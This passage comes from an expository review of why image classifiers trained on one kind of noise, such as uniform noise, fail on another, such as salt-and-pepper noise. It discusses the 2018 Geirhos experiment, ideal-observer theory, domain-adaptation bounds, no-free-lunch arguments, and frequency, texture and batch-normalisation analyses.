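The 2018 experiment rules out two explanations for a network's failure on these two kinds of noise, that the distorted photographs contain too little information and that the network is too simple to use it. A network of the same design gets 79.4% on salt-and-pepper noise, so the photographs contain enough information and ResNet-50 can use it. One network also gets 85.4% and 89.6% on the two kinds of noise, so some settings of the weights work for both, although training on uniform noise alone did not produce them.

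These results make the two hypothetical classifiers from the introduction, which agree on all images from one process and disagree on those from another, seem quite realistic. The uniform-noise specialist and the network trained on both kinds of noise were within about five points of each other on uniform noise but 83 points apart on salt-and-pepper noise. The size of the second gap could not have been predicted from tests on uniform noise alone.

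The experiment also shows that high accuracy on these distortions doesn't require a complicated, brain-like structure, since ResNet-50 is an ordinary feedforward network and Geirhos and colleagues trained it with a standard method. Dodge and Karam's results hadn't settled this question, because their fine-tuned networks were still less accurate than people.

The specialists' high scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took the photographs for their human experiments from ImageNet's training set, which is also the source of 16-class-ImageNet, so some of them may also have been among the specialists' training images. Such an overlap would weaken the comparison with people, but it would make the failure to transfer more striking, because the uniform-noise network would then have failed in salt-and-pepper noise even on photographs it had seen many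 times with the correct label.

Networks can exceed human accuracy in noise without training on the test photographs. Jang and colleagues kept theirs out of training, and their noise-trained network was still more accurate than all of their human observers.

### What it leaves open

All twenty networks have the same design, so the matrix alone cannot show whether the failure is specific to ResNet-50, common to networks of this general type or caused by the training method. There was also only one network for each training set. Two networks with different random starting weights can score the same on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. This makes small differences, such as 11.0% against 13.6%, hard to interpret, but not differences as large as 70 points.

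The noise was severe and was always added to a grey photograph at 30% contrast. This shared preparation cannot explain the failure to transfer between the two kinds of noise, but it limits how far the result applies to ordinary noisy photographs, which are mostly in colour and have more contrast. Lower contrast makes the object harder to see through the same amount of noise. A network that fails to transfer under these conditions might do rather better with mild noise on a normal photograph.

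The set of distortions was also narrow, and the C networks were tested only on held-out noise. Uniform noise seemed especially hard for networks, and every network not trained on salt-and-pepper noise also scored near chance on it. Geirhos and colleagues did not train a network on everything except blur, for example, so the experiment doesn't show how much a varied training set would help with an easier distortion. They conclude that adding distortions to the training images "may be insufficient" to solve the problem. They add that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them. But that matters less if a well-chosen set prepares a network for many others, and results on two held-out kinds of noise are not enough to show whether such a set exists.

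For a few pairs of distortions in the matrix, a network trained on one was slightly more accurate on the other than a network trained on clean colour photographs, and for other pairs it was less accurate. The near-zero transfer between the two kinds of noise is the extreme case and is not typical of every pair.

### Whether the result was to be expected

Geirhos and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. One of the three reviewers praised the human experiments but found the overall conclusions "unsurprising". The reviewer argued that networks naturally do badly on data they have not trained for, and that the paper offered little analysis beyond the fact that they fail on new distortions. The reviewer was more surprised that networks trained on colour photographs did so well on greyscale ones.

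According to the reviewer's summary, the authors replied that the exact points at which people and networks diverge deserve study. The reviewer agreed completely but still wanted an explanation of why networks generalise to some distortions and not to others.

The objection is right that learning theory did not guarantee success on new distortions, and Dodge and Karam had already shown that training on noisy images does little to improve performance on blurred ones. They had also called it "not surprising" that networks trained on clean images do poorly on distorted ones.

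Networks often handle distortions they were not trained on, so predicting that they will always fail is a mistake. Networks trained on colour photographs cope with greyscale, and VGG-16 got much better at strong defocus after training on camera shake. Before 2018, one could reasonably have expected transfer between two kinds of random pixel noise that look alike, but networks trained on one did very badly on the other. The size of the failure is also informative, since someone who expected "quite poor" performance might not have expected 6.2% accuracy with four-fifths of the pixels intact.

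A more general version of the objection appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that an algorithm's gains on some inputs are offset by losses on others. If so, a network that specialises in uniform noise should get worse on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues reply in a footnote that the theorem covers all possible inputs, while they are interested only in natural photographs with distortions, a tiny part of that space. People do well on many distortions at once, so a trade-off isn't inevitable here. The network they trained on both kinds of noise also did well on both.

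The reviewer's request for an explanation seems to me the strongest part of the criticism.

### Similar experiments with other networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole 2018 matrix with a newer kind of network, such as a vision transformer, but other researchers have run experiments that overlap with it.

Jang and colleagues found that narrow training also harmed VGG-19. They trained it on photographs blended with noise at one fixed strength and then tested it at all strengths. Heavier training noise let the network tolerate more noise but made it worse at recognising clean photographs. Mixing clean photographs into the training solved this, as it had for Vasiljevic and colleagues and in the 2018 experiment. The best results came when the noisy training images were 20% photograph and 80% noise. At 10% photograph, the task became too hard and the network learned less.

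The closest counterpart to the matrix is an experiment by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. For each of the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C, they trained a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 on 100 of ImageNet's classes. Half of each network's training images were clean. They then tested how much training on one distortion helped with each of the others.

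To measure this, they first define a network's robustness to a distortion, $R$, as its accuracy on distorted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Write $R_j^{(i)}$ for the robustness to distortion $j$ of a network trained on distortion $i$, with $i = 0$ for a network trained only on clean images. The overlap between distortions 1 and 2 is

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{(0)}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}.$$

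Each fraction is the gain from training on the other distortion divided by the gain from training on the tested distortion itself. An overlap of 1 means that, on average, training on the other distortion helps as much as training on the tested one, and an overlap of 0 means that it does not help.

This formula does not work directly on the 2018 results, because a specialist with only 8.1% accuracy on clean photographs would have an unrealistically high $R$. Using plain accuracies in place of $R$, and chance accuracy for the clean-trained network on both kinds of noise, gives an overlap of about 0.03 between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise.

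By contrast, Laugros and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C, one of which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, overlapped strongly, so a network trained on one was also fairly robust to the others. Blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly. The patterns for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were very similar, which suggests that the choice between them was not important.

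This conflicts with any general claim that training on one kind of noise is useless for another. But the two experiments differ too much for this to count as a failed replication. Laugros and colleagues kept half of the training images clean, ImageNet-C adds its noise to colour photographs without first reducing their contrast to 30%, and the kinds of noise are different. Any of these differences could be responsible, and comparing the two studies cannot show which ones are.

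Laugros and colleagues also found cases with no transfer. Two further distortions they tried had zero overlap with each of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One paints a border of a single shade of grey around the image, and the other covers part of it with a grey square. They then tested four versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had made more robust to ImageNet-C. Three of the four did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both the border and the square.

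*Navigating Noise* (2023), a study of noise in training, cites 2019 work by Kang and colleagues as confirming the 2018 result, because it found that robustness to one type of noise does not necessarily carry over to another. That work also deals with adversarial training, in which the training program alters each image in ways computed to fool the network. These changes are very different from random noise, so the work supports the general pattern but does not repeat the 2018 experiment.

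## Theory: why matched training can beat humans and still not transfer

A specialised network can beat people because people use only a small part of the information in a noisy image. Vision scientists measure that part by comparing people with an ideal observer, the decision rule with the highest possible accuracy when the signal and the noise distribution are known exactly. But the best rule for one type of noise can be useless for another.

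### How efficiently people see through noise

Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, used four simple solids: a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid. They drew each solid from eight viewpoints and added Gaussian noise. A person saw one of the 32 pictures for a second and pressed one of four buttons. The ideal observer was a computer program that stored all 32 clean pictures. For a noisy image $R$, it computed a score for each object $i$,

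$$L(i) = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert R - T_{ij}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) P(T_{ij}),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the clean picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $j$, $P(T_{ij})$ is how often that picture occurs, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The double bars stand for the length of the difference between two images, so their square is the sum of the squared pixel differences. A clean picture that closely resembles the noisy one adds a lot to its object's score, and the program chose the object with the highest score.

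Tjan and colleagues then found the contrast at which each observer was right 79% of the time. A person's efficiency is the signal energy that the ideal observer needs at that point, divided by the energy that the person needs. Energy is squared contrast summed over the picture, so

$$\eta = \frac{E_\text{ideal}}{E_\text{human}} = \left(\frac{c_\text{ideal}}{c_\text{human}}\right)^2.$$

In strong noise, an efficiency of 10% means that the ideal observer could match the person with a tenth of the available samples.

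People were 2.7% efficient with line drawings, 3.3% with shaded objects, 4.5% with large silhouettes and 7.8% with small ones. They needed about three to six times as much contrast as the ideal observer. Only two people took part, both of them authors of the paper, but they had practised the task so much that inexperience can't explain their low efficiency.

Efficiency varies with the task. For letters, Tjan and colleagues measured 12 to 16%, and *Why use noise?* (Pelli and Farell, 1999) reports close to 10%. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* reports roughly 1% for short words, and *Object classification for human and ideal observers* (Liu, Knill and Kersten) reports up to 20% for bent-wire objects. Pelli and Farell also report that letter efficiency stayed the same for viewing times from 60 milliseconds to 4 seconds. If this also holds for photographs, longer viewing would not have closed much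 of the gap between people and specialised networks, although recognising a photograph is much harder than naming a letter.

Part of this inefficiency comes with flexibility. In the main experiment, the solids always appeared at the same place on the screen, and the ideal observer made full use of this. When Tjan and colleagues let the small silhouettes appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice as much energy, but people needed no more than before. Human efficiency therefore doubled, although people had not improved. They had apparently never used the exact position, which is rarely useful outside a laboratory.

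Another part comes from the way people combine an object's features. In *Learning to detect and combine the features of an object*, Suchow and Pelli asked people to identify artificial letters made of small striped patches, while a computer either detected the patches or combined them into a letter. After 1,000 trials, efficiency was 15% when the computer did the detecting and 2.1% when people did it. Deciding on each patch separately discards weak evidence. This restriction roughly halved the ideal observer's efficiency but did not change people's, which suggests that they normally decide this way.

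A network can come much closer to the ideal if its training matches the test. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, trained ResNet-18 networks to tell whether a known pattern was present in noise like that of a camera sensor. They trained a separate network for each pattern and contrast level, on 300,000 noisy samples. The networks' contrast sensitivity was about 3% below the ideal for striped patterns and 6% below for faces. Squaring the ratio of network to ideal sensitivity gives efficiencies of roughly 94% and 89%. Matched training does not guarantee such results, however. For irregular textures, the ideal observer was three times as sensitive as the network, which puts the network's efficiency at only about 11%. The near-ideal results also depended partly on the task, since detecting one fixed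 pattern is far easier than recognising any dog.

Nobody can compute an ideal observer for 16 classes of photographs, because that would require the probability of every possible picture in each class. Human efficiency in the 2018 experiments is therefore unknown. The best possible accuracy is at least that of the specialised networks, so the noisy photographs contained information that people failed to use. A network does not have to be close to ideal to use that information. In the task with the four solids, a learner that needed twice the ideal contrast would be only 25% efficient but would still easily beat both people.

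### A 101-pixel example

The ideal observer in Gaussian noise compares whole images by their squared differences. Other kinds of noise require other rules. For example, suppose an image has 101 pixels, all 0.45 in class A and all 0.55 in class B. The two classes are equally frequent, and images within a class differ only in their noise.

Adding uniform noise of up to 0.35 in either direction spreads the pixels in class A between 0.10 and 0.80, and those in class B between 0.20 and 0.90. A value below 0.20 can occur only in class A, and a value above 0.80 only in class B. Values in between are equally likely in both classes, so they carry no information. The decisive values make up a seventh of each range, so a typical image has them in about 14 of its 101 pixels. The ideal rule has to guess only when an image has none, which happens with probability $(6/7)^{101}$, or about one in six million.

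If we replace the uniform noise with salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels, about 80 of the 101 pixels keep their exact value, and any one of them reveals the class. The ideal rule is to look for a pixel at exactly 0.45 or 0.55. It has to guess only if the noise hits every pixel, which has a probability of about $10^{-71}$.

If the two rules swap places, both of them fail. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the only values below 0.20 or above 0.80 are the black and white pixels, which are equally common in both classes. A rule that counts such values and goes with the larger group is right half the time. Under uniform noise, practically no pixel is at exactly 0.45 or 0.55, so the other rule finds nothing to go on and also scores 50%. (On a computer with 256 grey levels, a few pixels would land on those values by accident, but equally often in either class.)

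Some less precise rules work under both kinds of noise. One is a majority vote, which chooses A if most pixels are below 0.5. Under uniform noise, a pixel of class A falls below 0.5 with probability 4/7, and a majority of 101 such pixels is right about 93% of the time. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the probability is 90% per pixel, and the vote is almost never wrong. Another rule compares the average of the pixels with 0.5, which would be ideal if the noise were Gaussian.

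| Rule | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Count values below 0.20 and above 0.80 | almost 100% | 50% |
| Look for exactly 0.45 or 0.55 | 50% | almost 100% |
| Majority vote around 0.5 | 93% | almost 100% |
| Average brightness | 99% | 96% |

Training on uniform noise alone would favour the first rule, since it makes fewer errors there than the two that transfer. This is worse than the situation in the introduction, where two classifiers did equally well in training, because here the training loss favours a rule that fails elsewhere. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the majority vote is so accurate that no realistic amount of training data would separate it from the exact-value rule by their errors. Transfer from salt-and-pepper to uniform noise was slightly better in 2018, but the difference is too small to support a connection with this.

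The rule for uniform noise can also work on other kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, low values are more common in class A and high values in class B. Neither kind of value is conclusive, but counting them gives the right answer about 96% of the time. Whether a rule transfers depends on whether the evidence it uses still favors the correct class under the new noise. How different the two kinds of noise look to a person need not matter.

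The example shows how above-human accuracy and chance-level transfer can arise together, but not that the 2018 networks used anything like these rules. Real photographs vary within a class, so one pixel is never enough to tell that a picture contains a dog. The networks also trained on about eight noise levels, which makes a fixed cut-off such as 0.20 unreliable.

### Similar power, flat spectra

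The procedures that Geirhos and colleagues published rule out the simpler explanations that one noise was much stronger than the other, or that one was mainly coarse blotches and the other mainly fine grain.

The power of noise is the average squared size of its fluctuations, and the square root of the power is the standard deviation. Uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$. Salt-and-pepper noise moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.5, up or down, with probability $p$, which gives $0.5\sqrt{p}$. At the levels in the main comparison,

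$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.22.$$

The second figure rises only to 0.23 for the lightest and darkest pixels of a photograph at 30% contrast. Each network had also trained on both weaker and stronger noise than the transfer test used. The standard deviation is about 0.33 for uniform noise of width 0.6 after clipping, and about 0.16 for salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels.

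The spectrum of a noise describes how its power is divided between coarse and fine patterns. Both kinds of noise are independent from pixel to pixel, so on average their spectra are flat, with equal power at every scale. Engineers call such noise white. Salt-and-pepper noise also replaces a fifth of the photograph's pixels, which lowers the average contrast of what remains from 30% to 24%. That makes the task a little harder but can hardly explain a drop to chance, especially as a network trained on this noise performs well on it.

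So neither power nor spectrum alone can explain the failure, though spectra may matter for pairs of distortions that differ in them. The noise types clearly differ in the distribution of individual pixel values. One measure of this distribution is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the fluctuations divided by the square of their power. Kurtosis is high when a few large deviations account for most of the noise. It is 1.8 for uniform noise, 3 for Gaussian noise and 5 for salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of mid-grey pixels.

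Averaging hides this difference because the average of many independent noise values follows nearly the same bell curve whatever the type of noise. The curve's width depends only on the noise power and the number of pixels, so the average-brightness rule loses little accuracy when the noise is switched in the example. If the specialised networks had relied only on averages over large patches, they would probably have transferred much better than they did.

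### A bound on error under a new distribution

The example has two classes and a handful of hand-made rules. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a much more general result. Take a family of classifiers, a training distribution $P$ and a test distribution $Q$. Every classifier $f$ in the family satisfies

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

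The first term on the right is the error under the training distribution, which training makes small.

The second is half the divergence between the distributions. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of images from $P$ and some fraction of images from $Q$. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two fractions that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 1. It counts only those differences between $P$ and $Q$ that some pair of classifiers in the family can respond to. Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell images from $P$ and $Q$ apart. The better this classifier does, the larger the estimate.

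The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest joint error, $R_P(g) + R_Q(g)$, that any single classifier $g$ in the family can achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, so training on $P$ alone can't be expected to produce one.

On images from $Q$, $f$ can err only where $g$ errs or where the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_Q(g)$ plus their disagreement rate on $Q$. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on $P$ by at most half the divergence. On $P$, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R_P(f) + R_P(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two classes, but the same argument works for 16.

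The 2018 experiment provides an estimate of $\lambda$ for ResNet-50. The network trained on both kinds of noise erred on 14.6% of images with uniform noise and 10.4% of those with salt-and-pepper noise, a total of 25%, compared with 187.5% for guessing. The best possible network may do better, so $\lambda$ is at most about 0.25. A single network can therefore handle both kinds of noise well, so the lack of such a network does not explain the collapse in accuracy. The specialist for uniform noise erred on 19.7% of images in training conditions and on 93.8% under salt-and-pepper noise. For the bound to hold, half the divergence must be at least 0.49.

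Calculating backwards like this is possible because the failure is already known. Predicting a failure is harder, because the bound gives only an upper limit on the error. The 101-pixel example shows how loose that limit can be. For a small family containing only rules that compare the average brightness with a threshold, half the divergence between the two kinds of noise is about 0.19, and $\lambda$ is about 0.04. The rule with threshold 0.5 errs on less than 1% of images with uniform noise, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 24% under salt-and-pepper noise. The actual error is about 4%, so this guarantee is conservative but useful.

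The bound becomes uninformative if the family also includes, for each rule, a version that reverses its answer whenever the image contains a black pixel. Under uniform noise, every value lies between 0.10 and 0.90, so the two versions always agree. Under salt-and-pepper noise, nearly every image has a black pixel, so they nearly always disagree. Half the divergence rises to almost 1, and the bound now allows an error of 100% for every rule in the family, including the average-brightness rule, which still errs on only 4% of the images. A deep network could easily learn to detect black pixels, so its family is at least this rich. A bound of 100% is compatible with both perfect transfer and complete failure.

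With real data, the bound gets looser still. The divergence has to be estimated from a finite number of images, which adds the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. With 200,000 images from each distribution and a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a deep network, this term is about 45, although no error rate can exceed 1.

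Later bounds share the problem. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) took existing bounds that looked usable in practice, evaluated them on image classification tasks, and found that all of them were vacuous, meaning that they excluded no possible error rate. Much of the looseness came from the terms for finite samples. Combining the bounds with newer data-dependent techniques improved them greatly. But even a tight upper bound on the error could only rule out a collapse. Predicting a collapse would require a lower bound on the error or some knowledge of which rule the network has learned.

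### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch objection is that the specialists' failures are an unavoidable consequence of their success. In their reply, Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Wolpert and Macready, which is about optimisation. The counterpart for classifiers is a 1996 theorem by Wolpert, examined in detail in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). Under this theorem, every learning algorithm for two-class problems has an average accuracy of 50% on images outside its training set, if all possible ways of labelling the images count equally.

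Whatever the training data, half of all labellings put a given unseen image in class A and half put it in class B. Any prediction for that image is therefore right under exactly half of those labellings.

For the 101-pixel images, the theorem also gives the majority vote an average accuracy of 50%, because the average includes all the labellings in which salt-and-pepper noise scrambles the classes. But distortions, by definition, leave the class unchanged. Under the one labelling that meets this condition, the majority vote is almost always right, while the rule for uniform noise is right half the time. Because the theorem gives both rules the same average, it cannot explain why only the majority vote transfers.

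A combined rule could be almost perfect under both kinds of noise, so there need not be a trade-off between them. The rule would first check whether any pixel is completely black or white. If so, it would look for values of exactly 0.45 or 0.55. Otherwise, it would count values below 0.20 and above 0.80. But if a new noise replaced 20% of the pixels with 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0 or 1, the combined rule would treat it as uniform noise and its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the majority vote would still be almost perfect. Varied training could therefore produce high accuracy on every distortion it includes and little transfer to another. The 2018 networks that trained on everything except one kind of noise showed this pattern, but this explanation of their results is only possible and has not been shown.

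Goldblum and colleagues question the theorem's equal weighting of all possible labellings. Almost all of these are random lists with no description much shorter than the list itself, and nobody could learn them. Real labels have structure, which Goldblum and colleagues showed by using trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets well below the size random labels would need. Even networks designed for images favoured correct labels over random ones on tables of data, such as airline delays, rearranged into pictures. They conclude that real problems and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, which lets one kind of model do well on many problems.

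This convincingly answers the claim that learning in general is hopeless, but it does little to predict whether training on one kind of noise will transfer to the other. In the example, counting values below 0.20 and above 0.80 is hardly more complicated than counting those below and above 0.5, so a learner that prefers simple rules would not reliably choose the one that transfers. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between problems that a learner cannot solve and test images from outside the training distribution.

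The objection is still right that success depends on a match between the learning method and the problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a formula in which performance is the inner product of two vectors indexed by all possible target functions. The article adds that the theorems give no formal reason to prefer methods that succeed on held-out data over methods that fail on it, although hardly any scientist would choose the ones that fail. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that most standard algorithms are designed to use both data and a model, which is a set of assumptions that the user supplies, and that they are justified relative to that model. A network trained on uniform noise has such a justification as long as the noise stays uniform. To expect it to handle other types of noise, its designers would have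 to build in a further assumption, such as that changing the type of noise leaves the useful evidence in the image the same.

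## What analyses of the networks show about the failure

The rules in the 101-pixel example are hand-made, and a real network may rely on something different. To find out, researchers have filtered images, altered the statistics that a network stores, switched off parts of it and sorted its mistakes. If they change one thing and accuracy changes, they have found a cause, but a property they only measure in failing networks may be a side effect. Most of this work used networks other than the 2018 specialists, so it applies to the specialists' failure mainly by analogy.

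### Surface statistics

Any photograph is a sum of striped waves. The broad waves, or low frequencies, carry large patches of light and dark, and the fine ones, or high frequencies, carry edges and grain. Removing some of the waves changes an image's statistics but can leave the object easy to recognise. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, removed waves in this way to test how closely networks depend on the statistics of their training images.

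They made two altered copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One copy lacked the highest frequencies. The other lacked a random tenth of all the waves, the same ones in every picture. They trained a 200-layer network on each version, and another on all three together. These are the error rates:

| Training images | Tested on ordinary images | Tested without fine detail | Tested without random waves |
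|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine detail | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without random waves | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap was 28 points, and it was the same for a 92-layer network, so greater depth did not help. On photographs of house numbers, no gap exceeded 8 points.

Networks trained on either altered copy did well on ordinary photographs, but the network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors once the fine detail was removed. It apparently depended on detail it didn't need, since the network trained without that detail got only 7.1% of the same images wrong.

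Because Jo and Bengio changed only the training images, their experiment shows that the statistics of those images affect what a network can recognise later. Even the ordinary network was right about 77% of the images without fine detail, so the experiment doesn't show that networks learn nothing about objects. Jo and Bengio judged by eye, without measuring it, that people could still recognise the filtered objects.

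Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio suspect that this is only "a superficial robustness" and that some other filter would open a new gap. They did not test another filter, but the 2018 networks that were trained on everything except one kind of noise failed on that noise.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

Training with noise can make a network worse at handling other distortions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, so noise does proportionally more damage to fine detail. A network trained with noise should therefore learn to rely on broad patterns. Fog and low contrast mostly change those patterns, so the network should do worse on images with these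 distortions.

To test this, Yin and colleagues also trained networks behind a filter that removed either the high frequencies or the very lowest ones. The filter directly controls which frequencies a network can use. These are some of the accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over five levels of each distortion:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Filter removes high frequencies | Filter removes lowest frequencies |
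|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% | 49% | 40% |
| Impulse noise | 42% | 68% | 47% | 37% |
| Frosted glass blur | 42% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 40% | 65% |
| Low contrast | 44% | 36% | 35% | 49% |

The filters changed accuracy in the predicted directions. Removing high frequencies made the network better at noise and blur and worse at fog and low contrast, and removing the lowest frequencies did the opposite. But removing high frequencies added only about 5 points under noise, while training with noise added about 25. Unless a different filter would do much better, a network trained with noise must learn more than to ignore fine detail. Training with noise also helped with impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, a transfer that the 2018 specialists lacked.

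Yin and colleagues found a limit to their frequency explanation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with "fog noise", random noise that has the same average spectrum as ImageNet-C-style fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency disturbances, but its accuracy on the fog corruption itself fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest level and from 74% to 46% at the strongest. If frequency were all that mattered, accuracy on fog should have risen. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their content in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to the low frequencies destroy the natural statistics of the image.

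Frequency also can't explain the failed transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, since both have flat spectra and nearly equal power.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues may help to explain how networks can beat people. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with nearly all the high or nearly all the low frequencies removed. A network given only simple blobs of colour still got more than 30% right, and one given only fine detail that people can hardly see got about 50% right. So photographs contain useful information that people probably can't use, although this doesn't show that the 2018 specialist networks used it.

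### Texture and shape

People shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin tend to identify it by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such pictures with style transfer, a technique that gives one image the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat probabilities of 64% for Indian elephant, 26% for indri (a lemur) and 10% for black swan. If networks rely mainly on texture, that would explain why they fail under noise and blur, which damage texture more than outlines.

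Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with altered textures. This network classified images by shape and was also more robust to distortions. Geirhos and colleagues cite the result at the end of their 2018 paper on noise and call a shape bias a "very promising avenue" towards general robustness to noise.

This intervention changed two things at once. Stylized-ImageNet encourages a network to use shape, but it also contains a much greater variety of textures than ordinary photographs do. The network's robustness might come from that variety, with the preference for shape as a by-product. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale evaluations by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) as evidence that several assumptions linking such biases to robustness do not hold.

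In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) analysed 15 newer networks on twelve sets of distorted images. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet averaged 62% accuracy, the same as people. Vision transformers averaged 71%, and networks that can use only small patches of the image averaged 39%. The low score for small patches fits the idea that overall shape matters but doesn't establish it, because these groups differ in many other ways, including the amount of training data. The 15 networks also don't include an ordinary ResNet-50, the natural baseline for the effect of shape training.

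Texture bias probably doesn't explain the lack of transfer between the two kinds of noise. Strong noise of either kind removes most fine texture, so a network with 80% accuracy under uniform noise presumably already uses something coarser. It probably doesn't use outlines the way people do either, because then it should have been much more accurate under salt-and-pepper noise.

### Out-of-date statistics in batch normalisation

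A network might also fail because its internal signals have the wrong scale, even though its weights could still pick out the object. Many networks, including ResNet-50, use batch normalisation to keep these signals in a steady range. Each layer has a number of channels, and each channel is the output of one learned filter across the image. For a signal $z$ in a given channel, batch normalisation computes

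$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network then rescales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network normally uses fixed values that it stored during training.

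Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and noise raises the mean to 5. With the stored values, a typical noisy image produces a normalised signal of 3, which would be extreme for a clean photograph. The next layer receives this extreme signal whatever object the noisy image shows. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on the noisy images returns the typical signal to 0 and brings any remaining differences between a dog and a bottle back into the range that the next layer can use.

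Schneider and colleagues, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), re-estimated the batch normalization statistics on distorted test images and found that this made networks more robust to common distortions. Their method needs no labels and does not change the weights. A mean and variance estimated from only a few test images are unreliable, so they combine these estimates with the stored values. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) describes a similar method, developed independently, and also reports a significant improvement.

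The update changes nothing else in the network, so any error it removes must have come from the out-of-date statistics. To that extent, the network still had the ability to recognise distorted objects, but its signals were miscalibrated. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because the weights may extract the wrong features, or the distortion may have changed the signals in ways that a new mean and variance can't correct.

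The test is also easier for an adapted network, because the network gets a sample of images with the new distortion and relies on all of them having the same one. A network given a single noisy photograph among clean ones does not have this advantage. People in the 2018 noise experiment may have had a similar advantage, since they saw more than a thousand photographs with the same type of noise.

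Out-of-date stored statistics could well be part of the reason the specialist trained on uniform noise scored only 8.1% on clean colour photographs. It had trained on photographs at 30% contrast. At full contrast, the photograph's own variance is about eleven times as large ($1/0.3^2 \approx 11$), so many of the network's stored statistics must have been badly wrong.

The stored statistics are a less obvious explanation for ResNet-50's failure on salt-and-pepper noise. The network's first layer computes weighted sums of pixels. The mean and variance of these sums depend on the photograph's average brightness and contrast and on the power of the noise, all of which were similar for the two kinds of noise, so the statistics stored for this layer should have been about right. Large errors could still arise in later layers, where the full distribution of the signals matters. Researchers could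 easily check this by re-estimating the network's statistics on unlabelled images with salt-and-pepper noise, but nobody seems to have published the result.

### One answer for nearly every image

ResNet-152's habit of answering "bottle" to almost every very noisy photograph was part of a wider pattern. Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly each observer used the 16 answers with the entropy

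$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of answers that name class $i$. It is 4 bits if all classes are equally common and 0 if every answer is the same. People stayed fairly close to 4 bits as the distortions got stronger, but the entropy of the three ImageNet-trained networks fell. The favoured answer depended on the distortion. Under phase noise, for example, ResNet-152 mostly answered "dog" or "bird".

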